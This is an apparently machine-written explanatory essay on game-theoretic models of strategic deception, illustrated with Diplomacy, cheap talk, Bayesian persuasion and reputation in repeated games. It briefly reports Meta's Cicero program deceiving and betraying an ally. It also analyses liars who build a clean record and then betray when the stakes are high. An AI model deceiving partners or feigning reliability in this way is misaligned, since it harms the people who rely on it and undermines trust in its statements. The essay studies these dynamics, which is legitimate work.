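# Does strategic deception become less effective as agents model each other better?

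## What counts as deception, and what counts as a better model

Strategic deception means causing another agent to hold a false belief in order to gain from what that agent then does. In the board game Diplomacy, for example, players negotiate in private, then reveal secretly written orders all at once. Suppose the player running France tells the player running England, "I will support your attack." The rules don't require France to keep this promise. If France means it and England believes it, both gain ground. If France is lying and England believes it, England sends its forces away from home and France can take the territory they left.

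Now suppose the two players get better at predicting each other. England learns to notice when a promise doesn't fit France's interests, which should make the lie less likely to work. But France also learns which promises England tends to believe, and can choose its lies to match. Whether deception becomes less effective depends partly on what we mean by "deception", "better" and "less effective".

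### Lies, bluffs, silence and broken promises

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, which is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but deception happens only if the other person ends up with a false belief.

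*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) gives an economist's definition of deception that suits games better. A speaker can lie just by using words with agreed meanings falsely, whereas deception depends on a model of how the listener will interpret the message. A message is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another that would have left the listener's beliefs closer to the truth, so even a speaker who lies repeatedly cannot deceive a listener who ignores every message.

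Whether a statement deceives depends on how readers interpret it, as well as on whether it is true. People exaggerate in letters of recommendation, but readers who know this discount the praise and end up with the right opinion of the candidate. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) point out in *Truth and Deception* that a literally true report can mislead a reader who expects inflated reports and discounts for it.

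Bluffing need not involve a statement. In poker, a player with a weak hand bets heavily, and the bet works only because the opponents cannot see the cards. Sobel defines a bluff as a deceptive move that the player would not have chosen if the others had known what the player knew. Concealment is harder to classify because it can leave someone ignorant without giving them a false belief, such as that Riga is the capital of Estonia. Mahon doubts that merely keeping someone ignorant counts as deceiving them. Sobel's definition of deception is broader, since it covers partial disclosure whenever the speaker could have disclosed everything. The narrower usage is more convenient here, so silence counts as strategic deception when it creates or sustains a false belief from which the silent party gains.

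A speaker can also make a promise sincerely and later break it. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) sets two requirements for an honest commitment: the speaker must mean it at the time, and must then keep it. Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing program built by Meta, promised to defend England when it had already agreed with Germany to attack, which is strategic deception. It also agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed an attack to Germany, which may have been only a betrayal. If so, England lost just as much as it would have from a deception, but even a perfect reading of Cicero's intentions at the moment of the promise would not have helped, because there was no false intention to find. England would have needed a model of what Cicero was going to want later.

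Park and colleagues leave open whether a program like Cicero has intentions. They define deception by behaviour, as systematically inducing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than truth.

### How a model of another agent can improve

An agent's model of another agent is whatever it uses to predict the other's preferences, intentions, beliefs or actions. This model could be an explicit calculation or a habit learned over thousands of games.

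The most obvious way to improve a model of another agent is to make its predictions more accurate. Liars' predictions are often inaccurate. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) had people record truthful and false video messages about news events. The senders expected their truthful messages to be more believable, but they were mistaken. When their task was to persuade, most told the truth even though they had an incentive to lie. Without that task, most lied for the money. People who corrected this mistake about their listeners would presumably lie more, so it isn't obvious that more accurate speakers would be more honest.

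A model can also get deeper, which means adding nested steps of the kind in "I think that you think that I think". The number of steps is called the depth of modelling, or the order of theory of mind. Mahon retells a joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Pavel says he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, because he thinks Pavel said Pinsk only to make him believe Minsk, when Pavel is in fact going to Pinsk. A listener who takes Pavel at his word believes Pinsk, and one who expects a simple lie concludes Minsk. Trofim expects Pavel to have foreseen that suspicion, so he concludes Pinsk. Each extra step flips the answer, so depth helps only when it fits the speaker. If the speaker is simply honest, a listener who expects a simple lie will pick the wrong town.

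Programmers can build some of this depth into a lie detector. In the computer model from *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), "smart" agents compare each message with two guesses, one about what the speaker believes and one about what the speaker wants them to believe. The closer the message is to the second guess, the more they suspect a lie. According to the paper, a deceiver that knew about this test could get around it or even exploit it.

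Finally, the effect depends on which agent improves. Modelling is mutual when both agents get better models of each other and one-sided when only one does. If only England improves, it should catch more lies. If only France improves, it should choose better lies. If both improve, it is much less clear whether deception becomes more or less effective.

### Games, beliefs and the trust rule

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' actions as well as its own, and a payoff is the number that measures that result. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and it can involve dishonesty or leave players with poor results.

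In an incomplete-information game, some player does not know another's payoffs or type. A player's type consists of private facts that others must infer, such as its preferences or honesty. In Diplomacy, England can see the whole board and still not know what sort of partner France is. The promises they exchange are cheap talk, messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs.

Equilibrium already assumes that players model each other well, since each correctly expects the others' strategies. But they may still not know each other's private information, and Sobel shows that this makes deception possible even between fully rational players. Suppose France says "I will support you" whenever it means to, and sometimes when it doesn't. Even if England knows this strategy exactly, it can't tell whether a particular promise is sincere, and a false one leaves its beliefs further from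 the truth than an honest refusal would have.

England can update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The chance that a partner is honest, given some conduct, is the chance that the partner is honest and behaves that way, divided by the total chance of seeing that conduct from either sort of partner. Suppose England first puts the chance that France is honest at 0.6, and thinks that honest players always keep small promises while liars keep half of them. After one kept promise, England's estimate rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75. After two, it is about 0.86.

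A player's reputation is what others believe about its type based on its past conduct. Reputation matters most in a repeated game, where the same players meet over many rounds and can react to what happened before. In each round, a player is also tempted by the deviation gain, which is the most it can gain immediately by breaking from the cooperative outcome while the others keep to it.

Suppose England gains 2 by trusting an honest partner, loses 6 by trusting a liar, and gets nothing if it stays at home. If the partner is honest with probability *p*, trusting yields 2*p* − 6(1 − *p*) on average. The trust rule is to act on a promise only when this is positive, which requires *p* to exceed 6/(2 + 6) = 0.75. In the example above, one kept promise raises *p* to exactly 0.75, where England is indifferent, and a second raises it further. A liar can do the same calculation and may decide that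 keeping two small promises is worthwhile if it makes one large betrayal possible.

### Three measures of effectiveness

"Less effective" can mean that targets believe a smaller share of the lies they hear, that lying brings a smaller gain over honest play, or that agents lie less often once none of them has a reason to change strategy.

The detection rate is the share of lies that the target recognises as lies. As it rises, the share of lies believed falls. But a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of honest messages that the target wrongly treats as lies. A listener who treats every message as a lie catches every lie but learns nothing. Ștefan Sarkadi makes the related point, in Castagna, Mosca and colleagues' *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020), that a model of deception should separate the ability to detect deceit from a tendency to believe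 or disbelieve.

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) measures lying by the "truth-induction rate", the share of a sender's messages that are truthful in equilibrium. But the amount of lying is a poor guide to how much people are misled. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, as the penalty for lying shrinks towards zero without reaching it, reports become both wildly inflated and fully informative, because readers know how much to subtract.

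The three measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) study a speaker who always wants the listener to take the same action and a listener who wants to take it only when circumstances are right. A detector flags each lie with some probability and never flags a true statement. The speaker commits in advance to a policy for when to lie, which the listener knows.

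Some illustrative numbers show what happens. Over 100 turns, France means to support England on 60 and to attack it on 40, and it wants England's trust on all of them. It promises support on the 60 honest turns and on as many of the others as it can without pushing its promises below the 75 percent reliability that the trust rule demands. (At exactly 75 percent England is indifferent, and the model lets it trust.)

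| Over 100 turns | No lies detected | Half of lies detected |
|---|---|---|
| Lies told | 20 | 40 |
| Lies believed | 20 (all of them) | 20 (half of them) |
| Turns of trust France wins beyond honest play | 20 | 20 |
| England's total payoff | 0 | 0 |

Without a detector, France can tell 20 lies and still be believed, since 60 true promises out of 80 is 75 percent. With a detector that catches half of all lies, France can lie on all 40 hostile turns. The detector flags 20 of those lies, and 60 of the 80 promises that get through are still true. The number of lies doubles and the share believed halves, so France gains as much from lying as before. Once the detector catches more than half, France has no hostile turns left on which to add lies, so further improvements hurt France and help England.

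Much depends on the assumption that France commits to a known policy, which is a strong assumption for a Diplomacy player. Min and Ederer find that the same forces operate when commitment is only partial, though better detection can then sometimes harm the listener. With no commitment at all, France promises support on every turn, because it loses nothing by making an empty promise. Its promises are then only 60 percent reliable, so England ignores them. If England gets a detector that catches 60 percent of lies, 60 out of 76 unflagged promises are true, or about 79 percent. England now trusts unflagged promises and comes out ahead by 24 overall, but 16 lies succeed where none did before, because the detector missed them. *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* reports a similar persuasive effect. When the detection rate is low, more accurate detection makes lying more likely,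 while under other conditions it makes lying less likely.

Real people may not respond this way. Zeeshan Samad, of Utah State University, tested the prediction in an experiment in which a device flagged false messages with some probability. Senders lied no more often with the device than without it. Samad reads this as a sign that people dislike lying, which the basic model leaves out. An agent without that dislike might behave more as the theory predicts.

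There are three main views on how better modelling affects deception. The first is that it makes deception less effective, because a listener who understands what the speaker stands to gain will see through the lie or stop listening. The second is that it makes deception more effective, because a speaker who understands the listener can tailor the lie to them. The third is that the effect depends on who models whom, how deeply, and how many resources the modelling takes.

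## Why a listener who understands the liar is hard to fool

The case that better modelling weakens deception is strongest when two players meet only once and the listener already knows the speaker's strategy, meaning how often the speaker would send each message in each situation. The listener can't tell which promises are false, but it knows how reliable promises are overall and can discount them by the right amount.

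### Why beliefs average out

In the earlier example, France is friendly on 60 turns out of 100 and, when England has no lie detector, lies on 20 of the other 40. England's prior, its belief before it hears anything, is a 0.6 probability that France is friendly on a given turn. A promise raises this to 0.75, and a refusal lowers it to 0. England hears a promise on 80 turns and a refusal on 20, so its average belief is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6, the same as its prior.

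The same is true of any strategy that England knows. The chance of hearing a message, multiplied by the belief that France is friendly after hearing it, equals the chance that France is friendly and sends that message. Adding these up over all the messages gives the total chance that France is friendly, which is the prior:

Σ P(message) × P(friendly | message) = P(friendly)

If France lies on 30 hostile turns instead of 20, it makes 90 promises, of which 60 are true, so each one raises England's belief only to 60/90, or about 0.67. Lying more often lets France make more promises but makes each one less convincing.

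On average, listening helps England even on the hostile turns. On half of them it hears a lie and its belief rises to 0.75, and on the other half it hears a refusal and its belief falls to 0. The average is 0.375, which is closer to the truth than the 0.6 it would have believed if France had said nothing. England is badly mistaken on the 20 turns when France lies, but France can't push England's beliefs in the direction it wants across all the turns.

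### What a known bias does to talk

Many messages concern quantities, which a speaker can exaggerate, whereas a promise is either sincere or not. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can convey when the listener knows how far their interests diverge. In their best-known example, the speaker knows a number *t*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener chooses an action *a* and loses (*a* − *t*)², so it wants to match *t*. The speaker loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so it wants the action to exceed *t* by *b*, its bias. Both players know *b*, and the message affects their losses only by influencing the listener's action.

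Ignoring the actual rules of Diplomacy, let *t* be the share of its army that England needs to send to a joint attack on Germany. France has scouted the German defences and knows *t*. France wants England to send 0.1 more than necessary, so *b* = 0.1.

Exact reports don't work. If England believed France's reports, France would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. England knows about the bias, so it would subtract 0.1. France would then report 0.7, England would subtract 0.2, and so on until France reached the top of the scale.

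Vague reports can work. Suppose France says only "low" or "high", with the cut between them at *c*. When England hears "low", it knows only that *t* lies between 0 and *c*, so it sends the midpoint, *c*/2. When it hears "high", it sends (1 + *c*)/2. For France to have no reason to cheat, it must like the two responses equally when *t* is exactly *c*. Its ideal at that point, *c* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between them:

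*c* + 0.1 = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = *c*/2 + 0.25

This gives *c* = 0.3, so England sends 0.15 when it hears "low" and 0.65 when it hears "high". Suppose *t* is 0.25, so France wants England to send 0.35. If France truthfully says "low", England sends 0.2 less than France wants. If France lies and says "high", England sends 0.3 more than France wants. France would exaggerate slightly if it could, but the only lie available is a large exaggeration, so it tells the truth.

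At *b* = 0.1, France can use at most two messages. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) restates the condition so that each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.4. With three intervals, the upper two would take up more than 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the whole scale is only 1 long. At *b* = 0.25, even two intervals don't fit, because the upper would have to exceed the lower by the full length of the scale. At that value and above, France's reports convey nothing, and England sends half its army whatever it hears.

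The table gives the average losses when the players use as many messages as they can.

| France's bias | Most messages possible | England's loss | France's loss | France's loss if it always had to report *t* exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

France loses more than England in every row, and it would do much better if it were unable to lie. Sobel makes the same point about a wider class of such games, in which the speaker expects a higher payoff when the listener is fully informed than in any equilibrium. Because their interests conflict, information that both sides could have used is lost, and France still doesn't manage to deceive England.

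These are the best cases. There is always another equilibrium in which England ignores France and France has no reason to say anything useful. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the speaker learns *t*, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most messages, and that in this equilibrium the listener does better as the two sides' interests move closer together. (Kono and Kandori's 2021 *Corrigendum* corrects errors in the paper's proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.) When one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, every equilibrium leaves both players with what they would have got if the listener had ignored the speaker, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*.

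But England doesn't necessarily gain by seeing through France. Suppose England were credulous and France knew it. With a bias of 0.1, France would report 0.1 too much, except near the top of the scale, and England would send that. England would lose about 0.01 on average, a third of what it loses as a sophisticated listener. Kartik cites a related result by Wouter Dessein. In this example, if the bias is small enough for cheap talk to convey anything, the listener does better to let the biased adviser decide than to rely on cheap talk. A larger bias reverses the comparison between credulous and sophisticated listeners. At 0.5, a credulous England would lose about 0.167, twice what it would lose by ignoring France. So a better model of the speaker reliably removes false beliefs, but whether the listener ends up better off depends on how much information it loses as well.

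### Lies without deception

In the two-message example, France could instead say "high" whenever *t* is below 0.3 and "low" whenever it is above. If England knew this, it would send exactly what it sent before, although every message would now be a lie. Sobel proves that players can swap words like this in any cheap-talk equilibrium where messages affect what the listener does. In Crawford and Sobel's game, a speaker who is vague but never lies can also produce the same outcomes. The theory therefore predicts how much the listener learns but not how many lies it hears, at least when the choice of words doesn't itself affect anyone's payoff.

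True messages can also do harm. Sobel calls a message damaging if a different one would have led the listener to a better decision. When *t* is 0.35, France truthfully says "high" and England sends 0.65, which is 0.30 too much. If France had falsely said "low", England would have sent 0.15, which is only 0.20 too little. The same happens whenever *t* is between 0.3 and 0.4. England knows that about one "high" in seven will hurt it this way, but it can't tell which, and ignoring France would hurt it more.

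In practice, lying usually has a downside for the speaker, who may face an audit, have to fake evidence, or simply dislike lying. Kartik models this as a penalty that rises with the square of the gap between the claim and the truth. When the bias is 0.25, cheap talk conveys nothing. But if the penalty is added with the same weight as France's other losses, Kartik's formulas yield an equilibrium in which France nearly always exaggerates and England still learns a great deal. When the true need is 0.28, France claims 0.5, and England infers the true need and sends 0.28. An honest claim of 0.28 would backfire, because England would take it to mean about 0.11.

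When *t* is above about 0.66, France always claims 1, the highest possible value, and England sends 0.83. England's average loss falls from 0.083 without lying costs to about 0.003. France's falls too, from 0.146 to about 0.108, even including its lying costs. If lying costs were higher, the claims would be closer to the truth. If they were very low, nearly all the claims would crowd near the top of the scale, and England would learn little from them. This crowding happens because the scale has a top. On a scale without one, the speaker can always exaggerate a little more, and even a tiny lying cost lets the listener learn *t* exactly.

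Kartik also shows that a chance of meeting a credulous listener, who might overreact to a wild claim, can act like a cost of lying. The speaker inflates its claims here too, but a listener who understands this subtracts the right amount, so only the credulous one ends up with a false belief.

### Influence without false beliefs

A speaker can still steer a listener who understands the speaker perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to decide each case correctly. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50 percent. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to run. The judge sees these choices, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full results.

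If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts only the 30 defendants in every 100 who are guilty. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that an incriminating result is right only half the time, but that is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60. Her belief that a defendant is guilty must still average 0.3 across all 100 defendants, and it does: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

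In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor never lies to the judge. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and she gives each result the right weight. But she decides only 70 cases out of 100 correctly, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence, and the prosecutor gets all the benefit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker who can design the right investigation can produce any spread of beliefs in a listener who follows Bayes' rule, as long as those beliefs average out to the prior.

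The prosecutor has power only because he cannot distort or hide a result once he has it. If he could, the judge would ignore him, just as England ignores France when France promises support on every turn.

Influence of this kind also requires a good model of the listener. Robertson studies a judge who gives more weight to a wrongful conviction than to a just verdict, and finds that the prosecutor can still gain as long as he doesn't underestimate how strongly she feels. Suppose she needs to be 60 percent sure of guilt to convict. An investigation designed for a 50 percent threshold would produce no convictions. If the prosecutor knew the real threshold, he could design an investigation that incriminated 20 innocent people along with the 30 guilty, and get 50 convictions.

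In some situations a persuader has nothing to gain. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara give the example of a politician who tests a policy, hoping the results will make a bureaucrat work harder on it. Good news raises the bureaucrat's effort by less than equally bad news lowers it, so if the politician and bureaucrat start with the same prior, no trial raises effort on average.

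### What the listener has to know

The argument so far assumes that the listener knows the speaker's strategy. Suppose England thinks France lies on 20 of the 40 hostile turns, when France actually lies on all of them. England believes each promise is 75 percent reliable, which just meets the trust rule, so it trusts them all. Only 60 percent are sincere, so with the same payoffs as before, England ends up with 60 × 2 − 40 × 6 = −120 over 100 turns, when it expected to break even. England's beliefs are now wrong on average as well as in particular cases.

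This is the assumption that better modelling most helps to make realistic. If England learns how often France lies, its beliefs are correct on average again and it stops trusting the promises. A listener can also go wrong by being too suspicious. Sobel discusses an example from Kristóf Madarász in which the listener can pay to check a claim and wrongly thinks the speaker may know how much checking costs. When checking is fairly cheap, the listener checks too rarely because it expects the threat of a check to deter lies, but when checking is more expensive, it checks too often and trusts too little.

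A listener can know a speaker's strategy without knowing the speaker's type. In a model by Morgan and Stocken that Sobel also describes, some speakers share the listener's interests and others are biased, and the listener can't tell which it is facing. The unbiased speakers make everyone's messages more credible, which gives the biased ones more opportunities to deceive. A better model of the particular speaker would reduce those opportunities.

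The argument also depends on the listener's prior being correct, and better modelling of the speaker helps with this only if the prior is about the speaker. By studying France's interests, England can learn how often France will be friendly, but not how strong the German defences usually are. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, roughly, when two people have different priors, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own prior. If France puts the chance that an attack will succeed at 0.8 and England puts it at 0.6, France expects conclusive evidence to raise England's belief to 0.8 on average, while England expects its own belief to stay at 0.6 on average. This disagreement gives France a reason to reveal evidence honestly.

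Finally, the players need to be able to work all this out. Real listeners may reason only a step or two ahead, and a speaker who knows this can tailor lies to them. Even a very capable listener may struggle to work out which strategy to expect. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) proves that it is NP-hard in general to decide whether a cheap-talk game has any equilibrium in which the listener does better than by ignoring the speaker. No known method solves every problem of that kind without the work growing unmanageably as the problem gets bigger. More computing power would let players solve larger games, but the work would still grow just as fast. If the listener has only two choices, such as whether to trust a promise, there is an efficient way to find the equilibrium that is best for the speaker.

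## How repeated dealings expose liars, and why some cooperation needs uncertainty

In a single exchange, the listener can only discount what it hears. When players meet repeatedly, the listener can also punish lies and study the speaker's past conduct, both of which make lying less attractive. But a patient liar can build a good record on purpose, and some selfish players cooperate only while they are unsure about each other.

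### When a lie costs more than it earns

Suppose a lie earns France an extra *G* this round, and England catches it with probability *q*. If England catches the lie, it stops cooperating for good, and France loses *V* in every later round. France values a payoff next round at *d* times the same payoff now, and a payoff two rounds away at *d*² times, where the discount factor *d* is between 0 and 1. France may discount later payoffs because it is impatient or because the game might end before the next round.

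A lie that England catches therefore costs France *V*(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), which adds up to *V* · *d*/(1 − *d*). The lie pays only if

*G* > *q* · *V* · *d*/(1 − *d*)

Suppose *G* is 3 and *V* is 1. The table shows how often England has to catch lies to deter them.

| Discount factor | Cost to France of a detected lie | Detection rate that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.33 | None is high enough |
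| 0.80 | 4 | Above 75 percent |
| 0.90 | 9 | Above 33 percent |
| 0.95 | 19 | Above 16 percent |

At 0.7, France lies even if England is certain to catch it, because France values the future too little to protect it. At 0.9, England deters France by catching just over a third of its lies. The same condition determines whether France gains by lying in every round until England notices, because France faces the same choice each round for as long as England trusts it.

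A better model of France raises *q*, but this helps only if the future matters enough and the model avoids false alarms. Suppose *d* is 0.9 and England catches half of all lies. France's expected loss from lying is 4.5, so it stays honest. If England also wrongly punishes France in 5 percent of the rounds when France is honest, lying raises the chance of punishment by 45 percentage points instead of 50. France's good standing is also worth less, because France will probably lose it eventually even if it stays honest. With a false-alarm rate of *f*, the expected loss becomes *d*(*q* − *f*)*V* / (1 − *d*(1 − *f*)), or about 2.8. France lies because this is less than the 3 it gains by lying.

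A liar can also choose lies that are hard to catch. In an experiment reported in *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020), experts made announcements to investors, who could later detect some kinds of lies but not others. When the experts could build reputations, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones.

The formula also assumes that liars will be punished. Some Diplomacy programs are designed to punish broken agreements, but language models that play each other repeatedly may or may not punish lies.

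### Using a secret gives it away

A player can give away a secret just by acting on it. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this in the 1960s. In their model, two players repeat a game many times, one player's gain is the other's loss, and only one of them knows which of several games they are playing. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) works through some standard examples.

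The simplest such game has two possible payoff tables. One has a 1 at the top left, the other has a 1 at the bottom right, and every other entry is 0. For example, suppose a supply depot is in either the north or the south, with even odds, and only France knows which. Each round, France raids one region and England guards one. France scores 1 if it raids the region with the depot while England guards the other. Both players see each other's moves, but England doesn't learn the score until the end.

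| | England guards south | England guards north |
|---|---|---|
| France raids north | 1 if the depot is in the north | 0 |
| France raids south | 0 | 1 if the depot is in the south |

If France always raids the right region, it scores 1/2 on average in the first round, when England can only guess. England then knows where the depot is and guards it from then on, so France scores 0 in every later round. If France instead ignores what it knows and picks a region by coin toss each round, it averages 1/4 a round whatever England does. Over two rounds, both plans average a total of 1/2. Over 100 rounds, France averages a total of 25 by tossing a coin, but still only 1/2 by always raiding the right region.

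Revealing part of the secret doesn't help either. If England believes the depot is in the north with probability *p*, France can average at most *p*(1 − *p*) without revealing anything more. This maximum is 1/4 at even odds, and it falls to 3/16 if France's actions move England's belief to 3/4 or 1/4.

In other games, the best plan is to leak a little information. Renault gives another example, in which A and B are equally likely and again only France knows which is true. The numbers are France's payoffs.

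| | England plays left | England plays middle | England plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true, France plays top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A is true, France plays bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| B is true, France plays top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| B is true, France plays bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If France reveals whether A or B is true, England plays middle for A and left for B, and France earns 0. If France ignores what it knows, England plays right and France earns 0 on average. France can do better by choosing a row at the start and sticking to it, picking top with probability 3/4 if A is true and 1/4 if B is true. When England sees top, it puts the chance of A at 3/4. Left would then give France 3 on average, and middle or right would give it 1, so France earns at least 1 a round. The same is true of bottom, with left and middle swapped. England's best guess from France's row is wrong one time in four, so England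 can't rely on the row completely.

Aumann and Maschler proved that this is as much as an informed player can do in the long run. It can release some information once, in whatever way suits it best, and after that it earns only what it could by ignoring the rest of what it knows. This is because England's beliefs have to average out, as in a single exchange, so they can't keep moving. With two equally likely possibilities, a bound in Renault's proof implies that England's estimate moves by at most 0.05 a round on average over 100 rounds, and by at most 0.005 over 10,000 rounds. If France's conduct hardly moves England's estimate, France must be acting almost as it would without knowing the secret.

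England has to know France's strategy to follow this process, but not to limit its losses. Renault points out that England can work out its best strategy for a long but limited number of rounds, play it, forget everything and start again. This keeps France's long-run payoff close to the same level whatever France does. England could still use a good model of France's strategy to exploit France's mistakes.

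The limit is weaker if England can't watch the whole game. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, replaces England with a series of opponents who each play briefly. If they see past moves imperfectly, the informed player can sometimes earn more than against a single opponent. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) consider payoffs that depend on the distant future other than through a simple average. The informed player can still guarantee itself Aumann and Maschler's amount, but in one example the two sides' guarantees differ, so the uninformed player can't always keep it from earning more.

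### Why false reputations fade

A player's secret is often its own character. Suppose France deals with a new partner every round, with the payoffs below, France's listed first.

| | Partner trusts France | Partner doesn't trust France |
|---|---|---|
| France keeps its promise | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| France breaks its promise | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Breaking the promise always earns France 1 more than keeping it, and a partner should trust France only if France is more likely than not to keep its promise. In a single round, a partner who knows that France is selfish won't trust it, and each gets 1. But if partners think France may be a committed type that keeps every promise, a selfish France may want to pass for one.

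*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows that a false reputation of this kind can't last forever if partners see France's conduct only through noisy evidence. The payoffs above come from the paper's main example. For illustration, suppose everyone sees a good outcome 80 percent of the time when France keeps its promise and 30 percent of the time when it breaks it.

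Suppose partners are 99 percent sure that France is committed, and expect a selfish France to break every promise. After one bad outcome, their confidence falls to

0.99 × 0.2 / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.7) ≈ 0.97

France's partners go on trusting it after a single broken promise, so France gains an extra 1 and loses almost nothing. The same is true each time it considers breaking another. But if France keeps breaking promises, about seven outcomes in ten will be bad. The partners' confidence falls to about 0.23 after ten rounds with seven bad outcomes, and below 0.001 after twenty rounds with fourteen.

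Partners might instead expect a selfish France to keep some of its promises, and would then learn more slowly. But they can't expect it to keep them all. If they did, they would learn nothing about France's type from bad outcomes, so their trust wouldn't depend on outcomes and a selfish France would have no reason to keep its promises. A selfish France therefore has to behave differently from a committed one often enough for partners to notice eventually.

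The proof requires that every outcome be possible whatever France does, so that no single outcome proves a lie, but that partners can eventually tell different kinds of conduct apart by how often each outcome occurs. Partners must also have a single best response to the committed type, and when they choose it, a selfish France must be able to gain by departing from the committed type's conduct. France's type must stay the same throughout. In the main version of the model each partner plays only once, but Cripps and colleagues also give conditions under which a long-lived partner learns the truth.

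The result fails if partners can see every broken promise. One lie would then expose France and could end its partners' trust for good. France would gain 1 immediately and lose 1 in every later round, so by the deterrence condition it keeps its promises if its discount factor is above one half. Its partners may then never find out that it is selfish. Better monitoring can therefore stop France's lies while preserving a false belief about what France is like.

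A false reputation can be worth a lot before it fades. With the numbers above, France can average at most 1.6 a round if partners know it is selfish. If they think there is even a small chance that it is committed, this rises to nearly 2, provided France is patient enough. Early partners also gain, because France mostly keeps its promises to them. Later partners may end up in the outcome where nobody trusts France and each side gets 1.

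The theorem doesn't give a timescale for this, and many relationships may end before the truth comes out. A reputation can also last if something keeps renewing the doubt. For example, if France's government might change from time to time, old evidence is less useful for judging the current one. Cripps and colleagues think models of lasting reputations should include some mechanism like this.

### Honest until the stakes are high

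Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models an agent that has to decide whether to trust another whose motives it doesn't know. Since only actions can show that someone is reliable, both friends and enemies benefit from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy can keep its reputation intact by telling the truth until it would gain more from a betrayal than from keeping that reputation, and then betray the agent.

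The deterrence condition shows when this happens. If the discount factor is 0.9 and lying loses France 1 a round, France can never lose more than 9 in total. It therefore keeps its promises when a betrayal would earn it 3. But if England leaves its capital undefended and taking it is worth 10, France will betray England even if it is certain to be caught. Catching the lie afterwards won't help, so England has to predict it, which requires a model of what France wants and how much is at stake.

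France's record may not help much with that prediction. In the earlier example, two kept promises raised England's estimate of the probability that France is honest from 0.6 to 0.86, but only because England assumed that liars break half of their small promises. A liar waiting for a large opportunity may keep them all. Its record would then be identical to an honest player's, so England's estimate should stay at 0.6. If England still relies on 0.86, it will trust France too much when the large opportunity comes.

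If England understands the plan, it won't trust France on the big turn, so a dishonest France gains nothing by waiting and might as well lie early. But if all liars lied early, England could trust any France with a clean record, and waiting would be worthwhile again. The players can settle on a mix in which some liars lie early and others wait. Suppose France is honest in 60 of 100 such games and dishonest in 40, and it breaks a small promise early in half of the dishonest ones. It then reaches the big turn with a clean record in 80 games, 60 honest and 20 dishonest, which is just enough honesty to meet the trust rule. England can then trust France on just enough of those big turns to make lying early and waiting equally attractive to a dishonest France. Mutual modelling halves the number of liars who wait for the big turn, but it doesn't eliminate them.

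### Cooperation that depends on doubt

England's uncertainty about France has mostly hurt England so far, but it can sometimes help both countries. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns each 0. If only one defects, it earns 1.5 and the other loses 0.5.

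If the players know that they will play exactly 1,000 rounds, and each knows that the other is selfish and rational, they never cooperate. Both defect in the last round because no later round depends on it. They also defect in round 999, because nothing they do then can change what happens in round 1,000. The same argument applies to round 998 and every round before it. Both players earn 0, when they could have earned 1,000 by cooperating throughout.

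Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, add doubt about the other player. England thinks France is probably selfish and rational, but that there is a small chance it plays only tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying England's previous move.

Suppose this chance is 10 percent. England could cooperate until France first defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. If France is the tit-for-tat type, this earns England 1 every round. If France is selfish, England loses at most 0.5 overall. With 100 rounds left, England expects at least 0.1 × 100 − 0.5 = 9.5, much more than the 0 from mutual defection.

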